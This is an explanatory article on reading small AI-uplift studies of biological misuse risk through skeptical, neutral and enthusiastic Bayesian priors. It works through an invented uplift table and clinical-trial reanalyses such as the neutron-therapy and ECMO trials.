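# Skeptical and enthusiastic priors as a check on estimates of AI uplift

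## Uplift studies and the Bayesian terms needed to read them

Uplift is the change that access to an AI model makes in what people can do. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this change by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet, on tasks that matter for misuse. Most uplift studies published so far concern biology, where the worry is that a chatbot could help untrained people do planning or laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports that these studies increasingly inform decisions about whether and how developers release a model.

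The tasks in uplift studies are hard and the groups are usually small, so a result can depend on a handful of people who succeed. With so little data, a reader's conclusion depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Clinical statisticians face the same problem with small drug trials. One of their responses is to analyse the same trial from the starting beliefs of a skeptic, a neutral observer and an enthusiast, and see whether the conclusions agree. Anyone who learns a few terms can do the same with an uplift study.

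### What an uplift study compares

Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. People in the AI arm may use one or more models, usually alongside the internet, while those in the internet-only arm have just search engines and websites. Everyone attempts the same task, and a participant succeeds if the result meets a criterion the researchers set in advance. (Studies of written plans often use expert scores instead.) Because assignment is random, skill and motivation should be about equal across the arms, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference in success to the model.

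The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory definitions. Some organisations mean any gain in human performance, others mean only the help that a bad actor could get, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) ties uplift to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measures it against what a non-expert can do with public tools alone. Uplift can also be negative, although the word suggests improvement, because a model that gives confident bad advice can leave people worse off than a search engine would.

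The meaning of the comparison depends on the internet-only arm and the success criterion. Participants in the internet-only arm may still use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. If the model helps, either kind of access makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the success criterion should follow from an explicit account of the risk. For a lone actor with little skill or money, success might mean completing a protocol with poor reagents and no new equipment.

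### Why there are so few successes

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to education. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Studies of weapons-related tasks are towards the low end of that range. Most of the earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues list had between 8 and 153 participants, and their own study, with 527, is the exception.

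Money is part of the reason, though perhaps not the largest. A 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but according to a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the main barrier to running others is the need for skilled staff, more than cost. Recruitment is also difficult, because researchers can't enrol actual terrorists and suitable stand-ins may be scarce or expensive. Each repetition needs a fresh group of people, so a team can't simply rerun the study when a new model appears, as it could with a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for models). McCaslin and colleagues accept that practical limits may force a small sample, and ask evaluators to be clear about what a study of that size has the power to show.

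Researchers tend to choose tasks at which most people fail, because a task that most beginners can complete with a search engine leaves a model little room to help. Even a study with a reasonable number of participants can then record very few successes, and the number of successes limits what the study can show. The James Lind Library, which explains fair tests of medical treatments, gives the example of 4 people improving on a new treatment and 6 on an old one. If researchers repeated the comparison, the numbers might be reversed or equal.

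### One table, three measures of effect

Consider an invented study in which 120 novices attempt a laboratory task, half of them with an AI model.

| Arm | Participants | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 6/54 = 0.111 |
| Internet only | 60 | 3 | 57 | 5% | 3/57 = 0.053 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 10% / 5% = 2. (The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a bad one.) The odds ratio is the same calculation using odds, which are successes divided by failures, so here it is 0.111 / 0.053 = 2.1. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but differ more when it is common. For example, success rates of 60% and 30% also give a risk ratio of 2, but an odds ratio of 3.5.

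Calculations mostly use the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, called the log odds ratio, which is 0.75 for this table. A log odds ratio of zero means no effect, and doubling and halving the odds give values equally far from zero, 0.69 and −0.69. *A method of back-calculating the log odds ratio and standard error* (Hu, Wang and O'Connor, 2020) describes the log odds ratio as a commonly used measure for combining results from several trials.

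The log odds ratio also has a simple standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the experiment. It is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts, a formula that researchers also applied in *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics* to compare reports of side effects. For the invented study:

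√(1/6 + 1/54 + 1/3 + 1/57) = 0.73

The two success counts, 6 and 3, account for 93% of the total under the square root. If the researchers had enrolled ten times as many people and still seen 6 and 3 successes, the standard error would have dropped only from 0.73 to 0.71. If the successes had also grown tenfold, to 60 and 30, it would have dropped to 0.23.

A standard error of 0.73 gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.5 to 8.9. The interval contains roughly the values that a conventional test would not reject, from the model halving the odds of success to multiplying them almost ninefold.

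### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.49 for this table. If the model made no difference, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly about half the time. A result is conventionally called statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the researchers would report no significant uplift.

A high p-value does not show that the model provides no uplift. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so a high one means only that the data are unsurprising if that assumption is true. They may be just as unsurprising if the effect is large. Suppose the model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. With 60 people in each arm, Fisher's test would detect that difference in only about 9% of studies, and the other 91% would report a null result. *Replication of null results* (Pawel,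 Heyard and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the lower a study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, the more ambiguous its null result.

Even scientists often misreport non-significant results as showing no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of research papers do this. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in abstracts and classed 63% as wrongly presenting the result as evidence of no effect.

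A study can provide evidence of no effect, but someone must first specify which effects are too small to change a decision. Statisticians call this span the range of equivalence. The data must then rule out every effect outside it. If a decision-maker would ignore any odds ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, the interval from 0.5 to 8.9 is far too wide. Even a study with 600 people and 60 successes in each arm would leave an interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, which still extends beyond both ends of the range.

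### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Decision-makers usually want to know how probable it is that the model helps, and by how much. A p-value measures neither. *The Bayesian Approach*, a chapter of course notes on clinical trials, explains that Bayesian analysis estimates both directly but requires the analyst to write down what was believable before the data arrived.

That written-down belief is the prior, a probability distribution over the size of the effect. For the invented study, it assigns a probability to each range of odds ratios before anyone has seen the counts. One person might think values near 1 are by far the most probable, while another might expect a value around 3.

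The likelihood is how probable the observed counts, 6 successes against 3, are under each possible size of the effect. They are most probable if the true odds ratio is about 2.1, the observed value. They are about 60% as probable if the model has no effect, and about two thirds as probable if it quadruples the odds. The data therefore favour a fourfold effect over no effect, but too slightly to justify changing anyone's mind.

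Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution over the effect given the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Unlike a confidence interval, it lets people say that the effect has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which is usually what they want to say. That probability depends on the prior, and Halsey cautions that a badly chosen prior can make the interval much too narrow.

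If the prior is so wide that the data almost entirely determine the posterior, the credible interval for the invented study again runs from about 0.5 to 8.9. The probability is about 85% that the model helps at all and 53% that it at least doubles the odds of success. A newspaper could report the 85% figure as news, but it depends on a prior that treats enormous effects as no less plausible than modest ones, which hardly anyone believes.

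### Two readers of the same table

Reasonable readers can come to a study with different opinions. Suppose one reader has seen many tools help less in the laboratory than promised. Her best guess is an odds ratio of 1, and she is 95% sure that the true value lies between 0.5 and 2. A second reader has seen models do well on written biology tests. His best guess is 3, and he is 95% sure that the true value lies between 1.5 and 6.

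| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess before the study | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Best guess after the study | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.6 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 5.2 |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds, before | 2.5% | 87% |
| The same probability, after | 4% | 86% |

The skeptic's estimate has risen towards the observed odds ratio of 2.1 and the enthusiast's has fallen towards it, but neither has moved much. She still considers a large uplift improbable, while he concludes that the model almost certainly helps and probably doubles the odds. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they would give a developer opposite advice on safeguards while citing the same nine successes.

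More successes would bring their estimates closer together. If 60 of 600 people succeeded with the model and 30 of 600 without it, her interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.5 and his from 1.6 to 3.4. They would then agree that the model helps, but she would put the probability that it at least doubles the odds of success at 19%, and he would put it at 80%.

No single prior is the correct one, so *The Bayesian Approach* recommends using a "community" of them, and it warns that the choice is very influential in small trials. The US Food and Drug Administration, which issued the draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* in January 2026, expects Bayesian methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients. Uplift studies have few successes to count, so a reader of any estimate needs to know how much the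 conclusion depends on the prior.

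## How skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic priors are built

The two readers of the invented study chose their priors by intuition. A critic could fairly ask why the first reader was 95% sure that the odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2 rather than between 0.3 and 3. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) replaces this guesswork with a method that builds one prior for a skeptic and another for an enthusiast from the effect that a trial's designers hoped to find. The journal printed the paper with about thirty pages of comments from other statisticians, several of whom thought the method arbitrary.

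### The updating formula

The method treats the prior and the data as normal distributions, or bell curves. Let d be the true log odds ratio, x the log odds ratio that the researchers observed, and m the total number of successes in both arms. (In drug trials the events are more often deaths.) Then:

- Prior: d has mean d₀ and variance s²/n₀
- Data: x has mean d and variance s²/m
- Posterior: d has mean (n₀·d₀ + m·x)/(n₀ + m) and variance s²/(n₀ + m)

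The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the observed result. The data get a weight of m and the prior a weight of n₀, which is the number of observed successes that would carry as much information as the prior. Someone whose prior has a weight of 20 is as sure of their opinion as if they had already seen a study with 20 successes.

For log odds ratios of rare events, s² is 4, because the standard error depends mainly on the success counts when successes are rare. If m successes split evenly between the arms, the squared standard error is about 2/m + 2/m, or 4/m. The same value of s² works for the hazard ratio, which cancer trials use to compare death rates over time.

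The approximation slightly overstates the information in the invented study, because the study's nine successes split unevenly and its failures add a little to the squared standard error. The squared standard error is 0.54, and 4/0.54 is about 7.5, so the study carries as much information as 7.5 evenly split successes.

Both readers' priors carried much more weight than that. If a reader is 95% sure that an odds ratio lies within a factor of two of the best guess, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.354 on the log scale, and so a weight of 4/0.354², or 32. The data supplied less than a fifth of the total weight, so neither reader's estimate moved far.

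### Setting the centre and the width

The neutral prior has a weight of zero. Its variance is then infinite, so it is not a genuine probability distribution, but the formula still gives a sensible posterior, based on the data alone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call this a reference prior. They consider it in some ways the most unrealistic prior, but keep it as a baseline for judging the others. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*, an overview for clinicians, instead uses "neutral" for any prior centred on no effect, and reserves "flat" for one that lets the data alone determine the posterior.

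The skeptical prior has its centre at zero and gives only a small probability, usually 5%, to effects larger than the anchor effect. In a drug trial the anchor is the benefit that the designers assumed when they calculated how many patients to enrol. (For AI uplift it can come from forecasts, surveys or benchmarks.) A normal distribution has 5% of its mass more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the anchor fixes both the width and the weight:

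standard deviation = anchor / 1.645

prior weight = 4 × 1.645² / anchor² = 10.8 / anchor²

The enthusiastic prior has the same width as the skeptical one but is centred on the anchor, so 5% of its mass lies below zero. The enthusiast therefore gives a negative effect the same 5% probability that the skeptic gives an effect larger than the anchor.

*Bayesian Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Fayers, Ashby and Parmar, 1997) works through the calculation for a British trial of chemotherapy before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The designers expected two-year survival to rise from 20% to 30%, which corresponds to a log hazard ratio of 0.290. The skeptical prior's standard deviation is therefore 0.290/1.645 = 0.176, which gives it the same weight as a trial with 129 deaths and no difference between the arms.

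Because the anchor is squared in the formula, the weight depends heavily on it.

| Anchor (odds ratio) | Anchor (log odds ratio) | Standard deviation of both priors | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 23 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 4 |

A skeptical prior built from an inflated anchor is therefore easy for data to overcome. Spiegelhalter and colleagues warn that the recipe makes sense only if the designers' expectation was realistic, and that it often is not, because hoping for a large effect lets them justify a small, affordable trial. If the designers planned for a 90% chance of detecting the anchor at the usual 5% significance level, the skeptical prior carries about a quarter as much weight as the planned trial. Joseph and Shapiro, two of the statisticians who commented on the paper, thought this too harsh on designers who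 plan carefully and choose a modest anchor.

If the designers of the invented study had expected the model to triple the odds of success, the prior would have a weight of 9 and the data a weight of 7.5, so the data would supply almost half of the total weight.

| | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the prior (odds ratio) | 1 | none | 3 |
| Prior weight | 9 | 0 | 9 |
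| Best guess after the study | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.5 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 8.9 | 0.97 to 6.7 |
| Probability that AI helps at all | 75% | 85% | 97% |
| Probability that AI at least doubles the odds | 24% | 53% | 69% |

The skeptic's probability that the model helps rises from 50% to 75%, and the enthusiast's rises from 95% to 97%. These priors carry less weight than those of the two readers, so the posteriors are closer together, but the skeptic and the enthusiast still disagree about whether the model is likely to double anyone's odds.

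### Effects too small to change a decision

A decision-maker can use these probabilities only after deciding how large an effect would matter. The range of equivalence specifies this, and an analyst also needs it to claim evidence of no effect. Spiegelhalter and colleagues define the range by two limits. The old treatment is clearly preferable if the true effect is below the lower limit, and the new one is clearly preferable if it is above the upper limit. Someone certain that the effect lay between the limits could not make a definite choice.

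The range need not be symmetrical around zero. A toxic or expensive treatment has to do better than its rival before doctors will prescribe it, so the range often runs from zero to the smallest worthwhile benefit. The posterior then gives the probabilities that the effect lies below, within or above the range. A credible interval can also rule out some decisions. If it contains the lower limit but ends below the upper one, the new treatment may be equivalent to its rival or worse, but it is not worth adopting.

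People disagree about where the limits belong. Among nine clinicians planning a trial of accelerated radiotherapy, some would have begun to consider the new schedule if it improved two-year disease-free survival by 5 percentage points, while one wanted 20. Sheila Gore, another of the commentators, worried that supporters of a treatment might move the limits once results came in, and suggested having fixed reference values to appeal to. Later medical papers often call the range between the limits the "region of practical equivalence". *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* sets it at risk ratios from 0.9 to 1.1, only as an illustration, and recommends that clinicians, patients and health economists help choose the real limits.

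Safeguards take money to build and can obstruct legitimate biologists. Suppose a developer would tighten them only if the model multiplied the odds of success by more than 1.5. After the invented study, the probability of an effect that large is 45% under the skeptical prior, 68% under the neutral one and 86% under the enthusiastic one. The lower limit matters less in an uplift study, because a developer would leave the safeguards unchanged whether the model was useless or misleading.

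### The neutron-therapy trial

One example that uses all these parts is a late-1980s trial in which the UK's Medical Research Council compared high-energy neutron therapy with conventional photon radiotherapy for pelvic cancers. In March 1988, before anyone had disclosed results, interviewers questioned ten clinicians and physicists who knew the field. On average, they said they would recommend neutrons as routine treatment only if neutrons raised one-year survival from 50% to at least 61.5%. That improvement is 0.355 on the log hazard ratio scale, where positive values favour neutrons, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues took the range of equivalence as 0 to 0.355.

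The interviews also supplied a prior. The group gave a 28% probability that neutrons were worse than photons, 46% that the difference was within the range of equivalence, and 26% that neutrons were better by enough to matter. A normal distribution with mean 0.169 and a weight of 48 fits these figures. It is equivalent to having seen 48 deaths, 22 among patients given neutrons and 26 among those given photons.

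By contrast, the combined results of earlier randomised trials, which used different dosage schedules, gave a prior with mean −0.569 and a weight of 138. This prior is more pessimistic than the standard skeptical one because its centre is well on the side of harm.

By the interim analysis 151 patients had entered the trial and 59 had died. The observed log hazard ratio was −0.416, in favour of photons. The conventional 95% interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.40 to 1.10, so the result was not statistically significant. With the clinicians' prior, the formula gives:

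(48 × 0.169 + 59 × (−0.416)) / (48 + 59) = −0.154

The standard deviation is the square root of 4/107, or 0.193. The smallest worthwhile benefit, 0.355, is 2.6 standard deviations above the new mean, so the probability that neutrons are good enough to use is 0.004.

| | Clinicians' prior | Prior from earlier trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the trial | 0.169 | −0.569 |
| Prior weight | 48 | 138 |
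| Mean after 59 deaths | −0.154 | −0.523 |
| Probability that neutrons are worse | 79% | over 99.9% |
| Probability of a worthwhile benefit | 0.4% | practically zero |

People holding these two priors would still disagree about whether neutron therapy did harm, but they would agree that nobody should adopt it, which was the decision at hand. The principal investigator had suspended recruitment, and the monitoring committee ratified the suspension. The agreement doesn't depend on the exact shape of the clinicians' prior, either. In the discussion of the paper, Greenhouse and Wasserman allowed any distribution to replace half of that prior and found that the probability of a worthwhile benefit stayed within narrow bounds.

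Other commentators found the clinicians' optimism disturbing. Marc Buyse thought it "chilling" that expert opinion bore no resemblance to the results of earlier trials or the new one, and doubted that anyone should combine data with such a poor prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues replied that the clinicians knew about the earlier trials but had expected the higher-energy beam to perform differently. A check of the prior against the data gave their reply some support. If the prior had been right, a result at least this surprising would have had about a 14% chance, which is low but not extraordinary. Either way, the clinicians' optimism made the final result more convincing, because the data from 59 deaths were enough to outweigh it.

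### Which prior tests which conclusion

The neutron trial was heading for a negative conclusion, so the favourable prior was the harder test. Spiegelhalter and colleagues make this a general rule, in which the prior represents someone inclined to doubt the apparent result. The analyst should check whether a skeptic would accept an apparent effect, or whether an enthusiast would give up hope when the data appear to show little or no effect.

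Fayers and colleagues work through two sets of made-up results for the oesophageal cancer trial, because the real ones were still confidential. They treat a gain of 5 percentage points in two-year survival as worthwhile. In the first scenario, 100 patients have died, 60 in the surgery-only group and 40 in the chemotherapy group. The probability of a worthwhile gain is 95% under the neutral prior but only 68% under the skeptical prior, and they advise continuing the trial. In the second scenario, the deaths have doubled to 120 and 80. The observed hazard ratio is the same, but the probability under the skeptical prior rises to 91%, and they recommend stopping.

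A skeptic can also accept that a treatment works without accepting that it works well enough to be worth using. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two drugs for bowel cancer, the probability of some benefit was 98.5% under the skeptical prior, but the probability of a benefit worth the toxicity was only 35%, compared with 78% under the neutral prior. They suggest that the trial, which had stopped early, might reasonably have continued.

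The enthusiast's test can be applied to a trial of misonidazole, a drug that doctors hoped would strengthen radiotherapy. The trial designers' anchor gave the enthusiastic prior a mean log hazard ratio of 0.38 and a weight of 73 events. After 108 events, the observed log hazard ratio was −0.108, slightly against the drug. Even under the enthusiastic prior, the probability that the drug helped enough to justify the nerve damage it caused was then 1.6%. The Medical Research Council had stopped the trial in 1981 without a Bayesian analysis, and this analysis supports its decision.

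In a misuse study, the reassuring result is the null one, that people with the model did no better than people without it. Under the rule, this result should have to convince the enthusiast, who expected the model to help a great deal, while a finding of alarming uplift should have to convince the skeptic. A skeptic learns almost nothing from a null result, having expected it all along, so an analyst who followed medical practice and reported only a skeptical prior would make the reassuring conclusion easier to reach.

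The invented study fails both tests. Its non-significant p-value doesn't justify reassurance, because the enthusiast still gives a 69% probability to a doubling of the odds. The result doesn't justify calling the model dangerous either, because the skeptic gives that doubling a probability of only 24%.

The probability that should count as convincing also differs between medicine and misuse. In a third scenario from Fayers and colleagues, 300 patients have died, split almost equally between the arms, and the enthusiast still gives a 36% probability to a worthwhile gain. They recommend ending the trial because enrolling more patients would probably waste resources. A drug trial can stop because success has become unlikely, but a 36% probability that a model gives material help with a biological weapon would hardly reassure a safety team. A claim that a model is safe requires the probability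 of serious uplift to be very low.

Both tests apply to a finished study. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* concludes that a trial that runs to completion should have gathered enough data to convince both optimists and pessimists. Uplift studies rarely have enough successes for that, so the analyst usually has to report whether the optimists or the pessimists remain unconvinced.

### Other shapes and other centres

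Some people think there is a real chance that the effect is exactly zero, which a normal prior can't represent. Spiegelhalter and colleagues allow for this with a lump prior, which places part of the probability on a single point and spreads the rest over a normal curve. The data then change both the size of the lump and the shape of the curve. The new odds on the lump are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the data if the effect is exactly zero, divided by their average probability under the curve. Suppose half of the probability is on zero and the other half follows the skeptical prior with a weight of 9. The nine successes of the invented study raise the lump from 50% to 52%, so they barely help to decide between no effect and some effect.

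If the lump holds all the probability, no data can move it. G. B. Newman, responding to the paper, called someone with such a prior a "Bayesian bigot" and gave the example of a person who dismisses homeopathy whatever the experiment shows. He thought it useful to measure how bigoted a person would have to be to keep their opinion after seeing the data. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes formal versions of this calculation, which find the critical prior that would just overturn a conclusion.

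A second alternative is a prior with heavier tails than a normal prior. A normal prior pulls the estimate toward its centre in proportion to the prior's weight, however far away the data fall. A heavy-tailed prior pulls strongly on results near its centre but has little effect on a surprising result backed by good data. In *Specifying a prior distribution for a clinical trial*, an older post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the cardiologist Sanjay Kaul describes using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 on the log odds scale, which has the weight of just one event. Gelman preferred a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 2.5.

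*Bivariate Prior Specification for Bayesian Decision-Making in Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (Yang and Kwiatkowski, 2026) uses heavy-tailed skeptical and enthusiastic priors for trials with two main outcomes. It keeps the 5% calibration, but the 5% no longer fixes the prior's weight because the model treats the variability of the outcomes as unknown. The paper reports simulated trials with ten patients per arm and a strong true effect. Investigators holding either prior would proceed with a drug if the posterior probability of superiority exceeded 95%. When the priors carried as much weight as one patient per arm, the enthusiast proceeded about 7 percentage points more often than the skeptic. When the priors were equivalent to ten patients per arm, the enthusiast proceeded in 63% of trials and the skeptic in 7%, although both priors still had 5% in the tail. In trials with 50 patients per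 arm, both proceeded more than 99% of the time. Reports that use such priors should therefore state their weight as well as their tail probability.

Priors can also be centred on harm. *The effect of high protein dosing in critically ill patients* uses a prior that favours the usual dose, along with an optimistic and a skeptical prior. *Effect of intraoperative PEEP with recruitment maneuvers*, a protocol for reanalysing three trials of ventilation during surgery, specifies a pessimistic, an optimistic and a skeptical prior.

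A "skeptical" prior can be centred on a negative value, meaning that the treatment probably does harm, or on zero, meaning that most effects are small. Gelman (2026) draws this distinction in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* and recommends the zero-centred version as the default for clinical trials. The choice matters for AI because a person might doubt uplift on the grounds that models add little to a search engine or that they mislead beginners. If the skeptic in the invented study had expected an odds ratio of 2/3, with the same weight of 9, the best guess of the odds ratio after the study would be 1.1 instead of 1.4, and the probability that the model helps would be 59% instead of 75%. An analyst who reports a "skeptical" result therefore needs to say which kind of prior was used.

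### The objection that the priors are arbitrary

Many statisticians accept the algebra but distrust priors that represent the beliefs of imaginary people. John Whitehead complained that the skeptical and enthusiastic priors express "the hypothetical beliefs of hypothetical individuals", and regarded them as ways to slow down decisions. Andrew Grieve asked why the analysts didn't use the beliefs of the most doubtful and most hopeful real clinicians in the radiotherapy trial. Susan Ellenberg, of the US Food and Drug Administration, liked the general approach but found it no less arbitrary than ordinary significance testing, and expected long arguments between companies and regulators about how skeptical the prior should be.

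Spiegelhalter and colleagues partly concede this. They say the 5% tail is a convention, like 5% significance and 80% or 90% power, but they give reasons to think it is sensible. Most new treatments have little or no effect, so a prior centred on zero fits the record. The skeptical prior also limits false positives. If investigators look at the data five times and stop as soon as the skeptic's 95% interval excludes zero, the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5% when the prior carries as much weight as 27% of the planned trial's data. The standard recipe gives almost the same weight, 26%.

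They add that the enthusiastic prior usually resembles what hopeful clinicians think. In the radiotherapy trial the resemblance was only rough. The designers' anchor was 0.45, which gives a prior weight of about 53, while the nine clinicians' average opinion had a mean of 0.32 and a weight of 77. The average opinion was therefore less hopeful than the enthusiastic prior, but more certain. Grieve's alternative would have worked badly because the two most extreme clinicians each gave the other's views zero probability. If someone gives an effect zero probability, no amount of data can persuade them of it, whereas a normal prior always leaves some chance of any effect.

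A more serious worry is that researchers will choose whichever prior supports the conclusion they want. Stuart Pocock, who had published Bayesian analyses himself, noted that some people might call it cheating to create a prior after seeing the data. Fayers and colleagues answer that this problem largely disappears when deciding whether to stop a trial, because the analyst deliberately picks a prior that opposes the conclusion. Although an optimistic prior could unfairly strengthen a claim of benefit, it can only weaken a claim of no benefit. This is a good answer as long as the interested party doesn't set the anchor. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose an anchor so low that the "enthusiast" would expect very little uplift and be satisfied by a null result.

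The source of the anchor can be criticized even when nobody is biased. In the older post, Gelman argues that a prior shouldn't rest on a power calculation, because a reasonable working assumption is enough to plan a trial but a prior should meet a higher standard. He would rather derive the prior from similar experiments. A commenter on the same post dismisses skeptical and enthusiastic priors as arbitrary and also wants priors based on data. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* recommends skeptical priors to correct for over-optimistic early results, but warns against setting them without evidence about which effects are plausible.

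A skeptical prior can also give poor estimates. In *Developing a Bayesian hierarchical model for a prospective individual patient data meta-analysis*, researchers tried a skeptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.354, the same as the first reader's, in simulated trials of convalescent plasma. The estimates of the overall effect did not properly reflect the effect built into the data. The skeptic's posterior shows how far the evidence should move a doubter, but its centre shouldn't be treated as the best estimate of the treatment's effect.

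The argument revived in 2026, when the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published three commentaries on the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials. In one, Evans and colleagues warned that trials would lose their objectivity if they used priors specific to a sponsor or investigator. Gelman, who had written another with Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek, agreed that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, but pointed out that analysts can also build the rest of a statistical model badly. The three propose that analysts state the prior clearly and let readers assess how much it influences the result. Showing the posteriors under a skeptical, a neutral and an enthusiastic prior side by side lets readers make that assessment directly.

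The argument from past experience is harder to apply to AI. Spiegelhalter and colleagues justify skepticism about drugs by the many treatments that have failed, and accept that the same caution would be unattractive where new treatments usually work. There are too few uplift studies, and models change too quickly, to tell which of these situations AI resembles. An analyst therefore can't present the skeptical prior as realistic and the enthusiastic prior as a formality, and has to defend the anchor behind both with separate evidence.

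## Clinical and software trials reported under several priors

The examples so far came from the statisticians who devised or promoted the method. Other researchers have since applied skeptical, neutral and enthusiastic priors to finished trials, including one that had divided specialists. In these analyses, a skeptic and an enthusiast often agree that a treatment probably helps but disagree about how much. A software engineering experiment published in 2025 used the same method to analyze an effect of AI.

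### A trial with plenty of data

Wijeysundera, Austin and colleagues (2009) explain the method in *Bayesian statistical inference enhances the interpretation of contemporary randomized controlled trials*, using a trial in women whose ovarian cancer had returned. The trial compared conventional chemotherapy with a combination containing the drug paclitaxel. The designers expected a hazard ratio of 0.71, meaning a death rate 29% lower with paclitaxel. The observed hazard ratio was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.97.

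The skeptical prior, built in the usual way, has a standard deviation of 0.21 on the log scale, so it carries as much information as about 91 deaths. The trial's standard error was 0.088, equivalent to about 517 deaths, so the trial supplied 85% of the total weight. Wijeysundera and colleagues report that after the trial the skeptic would be 98% sure of some benefit and 78% sure of a hazard ratio below 0.9. The updating formula gives the other figures in the table.

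| Probability after the trial | Skeptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any benefit | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Hazard ratio below 0.9 | 78% | 86% | 92% |
| Hazard ratio below 0.71, as the designers expected | 2% | 5% | 7% |

All three readers would conclude that paclitaxel prolongs life, probably by a useful amount, and that the benefit is smaller than the trial's designers had hoped. With this much data, the choice of prior hardly affects a doctor's advice.

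### The ECMO trial

The EOLIA trial was harder to interpret. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in patients with very severe lung failure. Doctors gave early ECMO to 124 patients and conventional ventilation to another 125, who could still receive ECMO if they deteriorated. After 60 days, 35% of the early ECMO group (about 44 patients) and 46% of the conventional ventilation group (about 57) had died.

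The p-value was 0.09, so the investigators reported no significant reduction in deaths. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in mortality from 60% to 40%, and it had stopped early for futility, meaning a positive result had come to look unlikely. The journal issue that carried the trial also had two editorials with different conclusions. One was that routine ECMO was no better than keeping it for rescue, and the other was that "ECMO probably has some benefit in this context".

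Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*, reanalysed the deaths under a range of priors. They used the risk ratio for death, so values below 1 favour ECMO. They applied the 5% rule to two anchors, deriving a skeptical and an enthusiastic prior from each. The first anchor was the designers' risk ratio of 0.67, and the second was 0.78, the effect an earlier, much-cited trial had found for a gentler way of ventilating such patients.

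Because 0.78 is closer to no effect, the priors built from it are narrower. Each carries as much weight as a trial of 264 patients, compared with 100 patients for the priors built from 0.67. Goligher and colleagues' labels can mislead, because they call the prior centred on 0.67 "strongly enthusiastic" and the one centred on 0.78 "moderately enthusiastic", although the moderate one has more than twice the weight.

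| Prior | Risk ratio after the trial (95% credible interval) | Any benefit | At least 2 percentage points fewer deaths | Risk ratio below 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly skeptical (centre 1.0, worth 264 patients) | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.09) | 88% | 78% | 0% |
| Neutral | 0.78 (0.56 to 1.04) | 96% | 92% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic (centre 0.78, worth 264 patients) | 0.78 (0.63 to 0.96) | 99% | 97% | 8% |
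| Built from earlier ECMO studies | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.94) | 99% | 98% | 48% |

The strong skeptic began with a 50% probability that ECMO saves lives and ended with 88%, even though the skeptical prior had slightly more weight than the whole trial. The two weaker priors, each worth 100 patients, gave probabilities above 90%. Someone who required 95% certainty might still not accept that ECMO has a benefit, but nobody whose prior fell within this range would conclude that it does nothing.

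Goligher and colleagues chose a 2-percentage-point reduction in mortality as one possible threshold for a worthwhile effect, because it would save about 500 lives a year in the United States. They accept that it may be too small to justify routine use of a demanding treatment. Under the strongly skeptical prior, the probability of a reduction at least this large rose from about 38% before the trial to 78% after it. The probability of a reduction of at least 20 points, which the trial was designed to detect, was at most 4% under every prior in the table.

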